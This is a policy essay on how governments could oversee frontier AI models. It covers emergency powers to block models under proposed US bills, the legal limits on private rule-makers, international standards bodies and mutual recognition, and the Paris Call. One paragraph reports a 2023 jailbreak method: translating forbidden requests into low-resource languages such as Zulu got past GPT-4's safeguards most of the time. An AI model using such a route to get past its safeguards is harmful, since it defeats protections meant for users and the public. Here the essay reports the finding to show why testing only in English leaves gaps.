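In June 2026 the American government overrode Anthropic's decision to release a model, although it had no procedure designed for doing so. The Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence to export a particular item. The letter covered the company's Mythos and Fable models and came after researchers found that users could get around the models' safeguards, according to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026). Mills describes this as the first time the United States had applied export controls directly to AI model weights.

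The letter forced Anthropic to disable Fable 5, its newly released model. Export law can treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export, even inside the United States. A company that sells an online service worldwide cannot easily keep every foreigner out, which is probably why the licence requirement worked as an order to switch the model off. The White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. Thomas reports that informal negotiations led the government to lift both restrictions by the end of July.

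LawAI, a legal research institute, takes no side on whether the restrictions were wise, because people disagree about how serious the weakness in Fable was. It objects that the government was apparently caught by surprise and improvised with legally doubtful powers not designed for frontier AI. Anthropic also had no due process, meaning no fair chance to answer the case against it.

Export controls were also a poor fit for the problem. They restrict who gets a technology, but if anyone can get around a model's safeguards, an American criminal can too. Congress has exempted most export control decisions from the usual requirements for public consultation and court review, so Anthropic would have had trouble challenging the letter quickly. And other developers cannot learn from an informal settlement what they must fix to avoid the same treatment.

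But the restrictions did work quickly. If a government had to wait for a standards body to meet, or for Congress to pass a law, a dangerous model could have stayed in use for months. The bills that followed try to keep that speed while adding a procedure.

### Blocking models under the proposed laws

The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, has the most detailed procedure. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model, including one that a developer uses only internally, if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

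The Secretary would begin with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary judgement. Before issuing it, the Secretary would give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent. After the order, the developer would have ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days from the request to hold it and decide. If both used all their time, the decision would come on day 40, leaving the Secretary five days to issue a final order with written findings before the provisional order expired on day 45.

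A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by finding that the danger still existed. The first two orders could therefore keep a model off the market for about four and a half months. Courts could not review a provisional order until the final one appeared, except on constitutional grounds. In return, the order would have to state the conditions for ending it, and the Secretary would have to lift it once the developer had met them. This is a clear improvement on the Fable 5 restrictions.

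A developer that ignored an order could face a penalty of up to $10 million a day. That may not deter a large developer on its own, since a company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about $137 million a day. The threat of up to ten years in prison for wilful violations would probably matter more to its executives.

The bill would also make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any other restriction imposed for that reason. But Commerce could still use export controls by citing a different reason, such as keeping a valuable technology from a rival country, and a court would have to decide whether that was the real reason.

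The Act is much weaker at correcting ordinary problems. A developer must tell its independent verification organization (IVO) how it will respond to each recommendation, but the bill sets no penalty for declining to follow one and leaves it to later regulations to define when correction is compulsory. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the government would have broad access to information but could act only on large events. For instance, a developer would have to report the theft of a model's weights even if nobody had been hurt, but the Secretary could not restrict the model unless a catastrophe was close. Trahan announced revisions to the bill in November, so some of these details may change.

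The SAFE AI Act, which three House members outlined in November, may set a lower bar for emergency government action. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes "targeted emergency authority" over models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". If the final text uses those words without a minimum number of victims, the government could act on a threat to a single hospital. Under the outline, the bill would also include civil penalties and due process, and let states adopt stronger rules. By contrast, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reports. *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets of that restriction.

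Anthropic's leaked draft would give the government less power than either. According to The Next Web, officials could block a model only after showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government could act first and the company could sue later. Requiring a court's approval would protect a company from a president who wanted to punish it. The delay might be short, since American judges can issue temporary orders within hours. But officials would need evidence they could show a judge, and some of it might be classified or incomplete.

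*Anthropic's AI Bill* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports critics' complaint that the draft lets technology companies decide how many deaths are acceptable, under a headline about whether 50 people could be put at risk first. The FRONTIER Act's threshold is also 50. Both thresholds concern risk, so neither requires anyone to have died, but critics are right that a high threshold leaves the government without an emergency power over smaller disasters.

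Other legislators have proposed different powers. A bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action against a model and would require developers to keep the ability to slow down or shut down their models (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). Without that ability, a developer could not carry out an order to stop a model. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft with a similar blocking power and a legal duty of care for AI companies. None of these bills would create an SRO, so none gives the government a way to correct an SRO's rules.

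### Why American courts require government control

In the United States, a government that relies on a private rule-maker may have to keep the power to override it. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, Congress cannot give private parties the power to bind others unless public officials have real control over how they use it.

The doctrine's best-known case is *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936). Congress had let the largest coal producers and a majority of miners set working hours for the whole industry, and the Supreme Court struck the law down because it gave some companies power over their competitors. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins*, the Court upheld a new coal law under which private boards proposed prices and a government commission could approve, reject or change them.

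Recent cases about horse racing have tested how much control the government must have over a private rule-maker. In 2020 Congress created a private authority to write rules on doping and racetrack safety, and told the Federal Trade Commission to approve rules that were consistent with the law. A federal appeals court in New Orleans held in 2022 that this was unconstitutional because the Commission could not change the rules. Within weeks Congress gave the Commission the power to change them, and an appeals court in Cincinnati upheld the amended law.

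In 2024 the New Orleans court accepted the new arrangement for making rules but rejected the one for enforcing them, because the private authority could investigate and punish people without enough government control. An appeals court in St. Louis disagreed. In June 2025 the Supreme Court set aside both rulings and told the courts to reconsider. It had just upheld a telephone subsidy programme in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, partly because the private company that helped run the programme answered to a public agency that made the final decisions.

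In an early ruling in *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* in 2024, an appeals court in Washington held that FINRA probably could not use a fast-track procedure to expel a member before the SEC had reviewed the case. Frazier (2026) explains in *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI* that the severity of the penalty was crucial, since expulsion can effectively put a broker out of business. An AI body that could keep a model off the market would have similar power over a developer.

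These cases suggest that an AI statute should let the supervisor edit the SRO's rules, even if it seldom does so, and should delay the SRO's most severe penalties until the supervisor has reviewed them. But a dangerous model might cause harm during that delay. A public agency could avoid this problem by issuing emergency suspensions itself, as the Secretary of Commerce would under the FRONTIER Act.

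The doctrine matters much less for a body that only publishes voluntary tests. The Standards Authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would not need a government supervisor on these grounds unless a law made its standards compulsory. A government that wanted to make them compulsory would need the power to change or reject them, and enough expertise to use that power.

### How often to override

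William O. Douglas, who chaired the SEC in the late 1930s, wanted stock exchanges to lead while the government kept a shotgun "behind the door" and hoped never to use it. The SEC went beyond that role by using the wider powers it gained in 1975 and by shaping the exchanges' rules through informal pressure. Frazier fears that an AI self-regulatory organization would similarly turn into an ordinary federal regulator under another name.

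Frequent overrides can also damage a private body by giving developers less reason to show it their engineers' best evidence and more reason to hire lobbyists to sway the officials who can reverse its decisions. Good technical staff may also leave if politicians keep discarding their work. The history of accounting standards supports this concern. The SEC's 1978 decision helped oil explorers that wanted higher reported profits, and the pressure over stock options in 1994 helped companies that paid executives with them. The EU's hedging exception and the rushed change of October 2008 mostly helped banks.

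An override power can stop deterring companies if nobody uses it. An agency that hasn't written a technical rule for ten years may have nobody left who can write one, and companies will notice. A low number of overrides may mean that the body fixes its drafts in advance to avoid rejection, or that the supervisor approves whatever it receives. One way to tell is to publish the supervisor's comments on each draft and see whether the body makes changes in response.

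FERC, the electricity regulator, offers the best way out of this dilemma. It regularly sends standards back or orders improvements, giving technical reasons that engineers can answer. Because this is routine, a single order carries little political meaning and does not humiliate NERC. An AI supervisor could treat tests the same way, and replace them or withdraw recognition only for serious failures. It could also have CAISI write and try out a fallback test every year. That would keep the agency's skills up to date and make its threat to replace a rule credible without having to act on it.

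Overrides that relax a safety rule need more safeguards than those that tighten one, because companies have more money to lobby for them. A supervisor that found a dangerous gap in a test could be allowed to tighten the test immediately, for up to 90 days. To loosen a test, it would have to publish its evidence, name the companies that had asked for the change and wait for public comment. These steps would sometimes keep an unnecessarily strict test in place for a few months, but they would also make it harder for a developer that had lost the technical argument to get its way by lobbying a minister privately.

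## When several governments steer the same body

A private body that works across borders has to deal with several governments, which may want opposite things from it. ICANN, for instance, had promised the United States a public register of domain owners, but keeping that promise would have exposed companies to fines in Europe. Each government has less control than it would alone, because the body can cite one government's wishes as a reason for refusing another's.

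Companies also gain from having several forums to choose from. Meta, for example, rejected the EU's code of practice but accepted President Trump's unenforceable September accord, though leniency may not be the only reason. A government that wants to be stricter than others must still expect some developers to prefer making their promises elsewhere.

### Who gains influence in an international body

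*The New Global Rulers*, by the political scientists Büthe and Mattli, argues that a country's influence in private international bodies depends more on how it organises standard-setting at home than on the size of its market. They studied the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) and the two bodies that write most international product standards, ISO and IEC. Their research included over 200 interviews and surveys of more than 2,000 firms.

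In these bodies, expert committees draft a standard and try to reach consensus before anyone votes. People who join early can shape the first draft, while latecomers have to persuade the others to reopen text they have already agreed on. A country's companies therefore need to hear about a project early. They also need to settle their differences at home, because a committee can easily ignore a country whose experts contradict each other. *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (The Regulatory Review, 2011) explains that some countries' institutions are much better than others' at informing companies early and helping them settle their differences.

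Büthe and Mattli found that American interests tended to prevail in international accounting and European interests in product standards. In accounting, the United States had a single recognised body, FASB, while European countries had separate national bodies with different traditions. In product standards, most European countries have one main body, and these bodies coordinate through regional associations such as CEN and CENELEC. The United States has hundreds of private standards organisations, many of them rivals, and the institute that represents the country at ISO has little power over them.

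Companies' opinions fit this pattern. *Standards for global markets* (Büthe and Mattli, 2010) draws on a survey of manufacturers in five countries in 2001 and 2002. Among respondents, 87% of Americans and 95% of Europeans expected international bodies to write more of the standards in future. But when asked whether standards should be developed "first and foremost" at the international level, most Europeans agreed, while the Americans split almost evenly. These answers show who was happy with the system, which is only indirect evidence of who was winning. Europe also has an advantage unrelated to good organisation. Each country has its own vote in ISO and IEC, so European countries together have many votes and the United States has one.

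Trade law makes these contests more important. An agreement under the World Trade Organization obliges members to base technical regulations on international standards whenever possible. A country that loses an argument at ISO may therefore have to use the winner's standard in its own law. The agreement covers goods, so it is less clear how far it applies to AI models sold as online services.

Büthe and Mattli's claim that states play little direct role in private rule-making describes routine committee work better than it describes a crisis. The European Commission's threat to the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) in October 2008 succeeded within a week, and good organisation in Europe had little to do with that success.

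If the theory is right, American AI policy is badly organised for international committees. CAISI, the Frontier Model Forum and the planned Standards Authority could each send experts with a different view of the same test. A single supervised body for American developers would fix this and probably increase their influence abroad, even if no other country accepted its certificates. But American developers know more about frontier models than almost anyone else, so they might dominate a technical committee even if they coordinated poorly.

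A smaller country can improve its position fairly cheaply. It could make one organisation responsible for tracking international drafts, pay independent scientists to take part, and agree a national position before the first draft of a standard circulates.

### Why the United States kept its own accounting standards

American influence over the IASB did not lead the United States to adopt the IASB's standards. Adoption seemed likely for a time. In 2002 FASB and the IASB agreed to bring their standards closer together. In 2007 the SEC began to let foreign companies listed in the United States use the international standards without showing what their results would have been under American rules. A year later it proposed a "road map" for American companies to switch.

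The SEC planned to vote in 2011 on whether to make the international standards compulsory from as early as 2015, according to Clark Schaefer Hackett's *SEC staff issues final report but IFRS decision still to come*. It postponed the decision to 2012, and that July it published its staff's final report (SEC, 2012). The report made no recommendation on whether, how or when to adopt the standards (Cahill, *SEC Staff Publishes Final Report on Work Plan Regarding Incorporating IFRS*, 2012). The SEC never required the switch, and American companies still use FASB's standards.

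The Accountant reported that the staff had found "relatively less support" among American companies, investors and accountants for letting the IASB write domestic standards. Switching would have been expensive, since thousands of companies would have had to retrain employees and many contracts refer to American accounting rules. The SEC would also have lost control, because it supervises FASB alone but shares oversight of the IASB with other public authorities.

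A country with influence over a standards body may still not adopt its standards. By Büthe and Mattli's account, the United States was the country best placed to get its way at the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB). But the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), the domestic institution that gave it this influence, also gave it a good alternative to the IASB's standards.

American companies don't use the IASB's standards, but the United States can still put pressure on the IASB because it decided in 2007 to let foreign companies use them in US filings. In September 2025 SEC chairman Paul Atkins warned that the SEC might review that decision if the IASB did not get full and stable funding. The threat matters to the IASB because hundreds of foreign companies rely on the permission.

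Governments with capable AI testers may do the same. They could take part in an international standards body and influence its tests while keeping their own tests for models sold at home.

### The national palm oil schemes

A government can also respond to a private international standard by creating a rival, sometimes to protect local producers. Büthe and Mattli describe a 1986 Japanese safety standard for skis that no foreign manufacturer met, which its defenders justified by saying that Japanese snow was different.

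Indonesia and Malaysia, which produce more than 80% of the world's palm oil, each created a national scheme alongside the private Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil. Many growers and officials in both countries resented that foreign buyers and campaign groups helped to decide how they could use their land. Indonesia introduced its scheme in 2011 and made it compulsory for plantation companies. Its main growers' association left the Roundtable the same year. Malaysia published a national standard in 2013, opened voluntary certification in 2015 and made it compulsory from 2020.

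The national rules were weaker than the Roundtable's, at least at first. Indonesia's standard mostly restated duties that companies already had under Indonesian law, which still let them clear a good deal of forest. The Roundtable already protected primary forest and land of high conservation value, and in 2018 it added forest that stores large amounts of carbon and banned new planting on peat. A 2017 comparison by the Forest Peoples Programme, which campaigns for the rights of forest communities, ranked the Roundtable's standard highest and Indonesia's lowest of those it examined. Malaysia later narrowed the gap with its revised standard of 2022, which excludes plantations on natural forest cleared after 2019.

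The national schemes had higher uptake, especially in Malaysia. The Roundtable certifies about a fifth of the world's palm oil. Malaysia's scheme covered more than 90% of the country's oil palm area within about two years of becoming compulsory, partly because the government paid to train and audit small farmers. Indonesia was much slower, and by early 2020 its scheme covered only about a third of the planted area, although the law had required companies to take part for years. Small farmers hold about 40% of the land, and many lacked documents proving they owned it. The government planned to make certification compulsory for them from 2025, then gave them more time.

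Compulsory schemes can do more good than stricter voluntary ones if they reach the right producers. Carlson and colleagues estimate that the Roundtable's certification cut forest loss by a third, but that certified plantations held less than 1% of the forest left on Indonesian oil palm plantations. If forest loss is proportional to the forest that remains, certification reduced the total loss by about 0.33%. A compulsory rule that reduced clearing by only 2% on all the plantations would save about six times as much forest.

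It is hard to tell whether the national schemes achieved even that. Oil palm growers cleared much less Indonesian forest in the late 2010s than a decade earlier, but palm oil prices had also fallen, the government had restricted new permits, and large buyers had adopted their own bans on deforestation. Many European buyers kept asking for the Roundtable's certificates, so exporters often needed those as well as the national ones.

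National AI schemes could divide the market similarly. A developer that sells worldwide would have to pass the strictest test that any important market requires, so a weaker national test would hardly affect it. The weaker test would matter most for companies that sell only at home, which might otherwise face no test.

### Whether other countries should accept American verification

Google's June paper proposes a way to avoid testing the same model in several countries. Other governments would sign reciprocity agreements with the United States, and any model verified by the American body (the FARO) would be "automatically verified" in their countries too. Google hopes that the FARO would then set the world's benchmark for safe frontier models. Google calls this reciprocity, but the paper does not offer US acceptance of British or European verifications in return.

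Developers would save money and could release models everywhere at once. Governments without specialists would also get some checking they could not do themselves, a benefit Gondwe (2026) acknowledges in *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm*.

But foreign governments would have to rely heavily on trust. The FARO's first audits would be procedural and confidential, so a Korean regulator might have to accept a model without seeing the audit or knowing whether the company's safety framework was adequate.

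The Council on Foreign Relations analysts doubt that governments in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo would embrace an industry-funded American body. Their doubt is reasonable because the EU has its own law to enforce and the Trump administration reportedly tried for a time to keep unreleased models from Britain's testers.

Gondwe objects that under reciprocity, other countries could be expected to accept a system shaped partly by American companies. African, Asian and Latin American governments might care about failures in local languages or dependence on foreign cloud services, which an American body focused on national security might neglect.

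Language matters for catastrophic risks too. In 2023, researchers at Brown University got around GPT-4's safeguards 79% of the time by translating each forbidden request into several languages with little online text, such as Zulu. Newer models may do much better, but a test in English alone would not show whether they do. An American body could add more languages to its tests, but it would have less reason to if foreign governments had already agreed to accept the results.

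Relying on a single test also means one mistake affects everybody. Suppose two bodies each miss one dangerous model in ten. If every country automatically accepts the first body's verdict, one in ten gets through everywhere, whereas only one in a hundred would get past both bodies if their mistakes were unrelated. Real testers use similar methods and would often miss the same things, so a second test would help less than in this example, but it would still help.

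A failure can lead regulators to stop automatically trusting another country's approvals, as happened in aviation. Foreign regulators had largely relied on the American approval of the Boeing 737 MAX. After the plane's second crash, in March 2019, most of them grounded it before the United States did, and the European regulator carried out its own review before letting it fly again.

American and European drug regulators have a better arrangement than the one Google proposes. Under an agreement that took effect in 2017, they rely on each other's inspections of drug factories. Each side first assessed the other's inspectorates, and the Americans finished their assessments in 2019. Each side can still inspect a factory itself, and each still decides separately which medicines to approve.

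An AI agreement could work the same way. Governments would accept each other's test results, see the full reports and keep the right to repeat a test. Each would still decide how much risk to accept. This would save less money than automatic approval, but it would remove much of the duplicated laboratory work, and allies would be more likely to agree to it.

### How China steers its AI industry associations

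China is unlikely to join an American-led system, and it already has industry bodies that its government can direct. Its main AI association, the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, began in 2017 under the guidance of several ministries. A research institute under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology houses the secretariat, so state employees can influence the alliance's agenda and documents without publicly overruling its member companies.

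In December 2024 the Alliance published safety commitments signed by 17 companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Huawei. The companies promised to set up safety teams, try to make their models misbehave before release, protect data and be more open about their work. These promises resembled those Western developers had made to the White House and at the Seoul summit. One Chinese developer, Zhipu AI, had signed the Seoul commitments earlier that year.

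The Alliance's commitments were voluntary, but the companies depended on the government in other ways. Since August 2023, companies that offer chatbots to the Chinese public have had to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In February 2024 the national committee for cybersecurity standards published detailed requirements for these assessments. For instance, a model had to refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should not answer. The requirements focused more on political content, discrimination and similar matters than on weapons.

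This gives Chinese officials a quick way to make voluntary practices compulsory. They can ask the Alliance to try out a safety test with its members, then add the test to the registration process. An American standards body without a supervisor would have no equivalent way to make its tests compulsory.

The disadvantage is that an association so close to the government is unlikely to announce that officials have overlooked a danger. Foreigners also have trouble judging whether companies keep the commitments, because the evidence is largely what the companies and the Alliance choose to publish. Other governments have a direct interest in finding out, because anyone can download the weights of many Chinese models. They could test those models without China's permission and compare the results with what the developers promised.

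### What the Paris Call asks of companies and governments

The latest attempt to agree on common promises is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which came out of a meeting on 9 November 2026. President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted about 50 political leaders, executives and researchers, many of whom joined by video. The Dutch government's copy, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), lists nine governments as signatories, including France, Britain, Canada and Japan, and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The day after the meeting, Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, counted six countries and ten companies, so some signatures may have come late. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions.

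Developers that signed promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limits and known risks, and to build ways of shutting down models under their control, including during training and internal use. They agreed to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which lets a company argue that a particular evaluation is not appropriate or proportionate. They acknowledged the danger that people will remove safeguards from models with downloadable weights, but promised no particular remedy.

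Governments promised secure channels for employees and others to report serious risks without retaliation. They also recognised the need for laws that make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage in another country. Together with companies and researchers, they agreed to develop a common framework for evaluating models, publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format and share warnings about serious incidents. They agreed only to explore whether a new mechanism for cooperating on incidents would help.

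The French group CeSIA complained that the declaration is too weak. It sets no common risk limit at which a developer must stop, and no penalty for breaking a promise. Its most useful provision may be the commitment to comply with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities". If Britain or Japan recognised a private body's test, a company that had signed the declaration would find it embarrassing to refuse the test. The wording also lets each government recognise a different test, so it does little to stop companies favouring the easiest one.

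Two of the planned Standards Authority's three founders, OpenAI and Anthropic, have signed a promise to follow standards that foreign governments recognise, but the third, Google, has not. If Britain recognised a stricter test than the Authority's, only OpenAI and Anthropic would be committed to following it.

Publishing results in a common format would probably do more for safety than the broader promises. A government that tested a model could compare its findings with those of others and ask why they differed. Such comparisons would make a lenient testing body easier to spot, provided the governments agreed on what counts as non-sensitive.

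### Federal and state rules in the United States

American states and the federal government have a similar problem, except that Congress can settle it by preempting state laws, or displacing them with federal law. States can still add stricter rules if Congress sets a minimum. If it sets a maximum, they cannot, so developers have one set of rules to follow.

The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act originally proposed displacing more state law. Their June draft would have preempted for three years state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Those laws included a California requirement that developers publish summaries of their training data. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft would turn the existing floor of state laws into a federal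 ceiling. LawAI opposed passing the draft as it stood, but thought a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

The sponsors then narrowed the preemption over seven weeks of consultation, as Capitol Releases reported. The July bill, *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in only three areas related to catastrophic risk: transparency, outside audits and incident reports. States could still protect children, regulate how people use AI and set rules for their own purchases. The July clause would displace fewer laws than the earlier version, but for longer, because it has no expiry date.

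The July bill would still let state attorneys general request the verifiers' reports on the largest developers and sue developers that broke the federal rules. That would help if a president opposed to regulation left the federal supervisor idle. But the attorneys general could not go beyond the federal rules, even if those proved weak. California's new law on designating verifiers would probably survive, since developers do not have to use the verifiers.

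It is also unclear whether the clause covers existing state laws. It bars states from enforcing requirements that impose "new" obligations, which could be read as sparing them. But the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan names the existing California, New York and Illinois laws as targets, so a court might have to decide what "new" means unless the bill's November revisions settle it. The rival SAFE AI Act would set only a minimum.

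Developers have a fair case for uniform rules. A company cannot easily train one model for Illinois and another for California, so the strictest large state can in effect regulate the whole country. Requiring the same audit in a different format for each state would also be wasteful. But states can try out rules that Congress has not considered. CSIS describes them as laboratories for AI legislation, and Illinois already requires the outside evaluation that California and New York left out.

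Mortgage lending shows the danger of displacing state laws before equally strong rules replace them. In 2004 the federal supervisor of national banks exempted them from state laws against predatory lending. The economists Marco Di Maggio, Amir Kermani and Sanket Korgaonkar found that these banks responded by making more loans with risky features that the state laws had restricted, such as penalties for early repayment. Congress narrowed the exemption in 2010, after the financial crisis.

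The July bill could create a similar gap. Its preemption clause would apply even if the federal system had not started work, while the duty to hire a licensed verifier would begin at least a year later. Congress could avoid the gap by keeping each state duty in force until the matching federal duty takes effect.

Car pollution law offers a compromise between a federal minimum, which any state may exceed, and a federal maximum, which no state may exceed. For decades the Clean Air Act has let California ask for federal permission to set stricter standards, which other states may copy, so manufacturers face at most two sets of rules. An AI law could let states choose between the federal test and one approved stricter test. That approval would need firm legal protection, because in 2025 Congress and President Trump revoked several of California's permissions.
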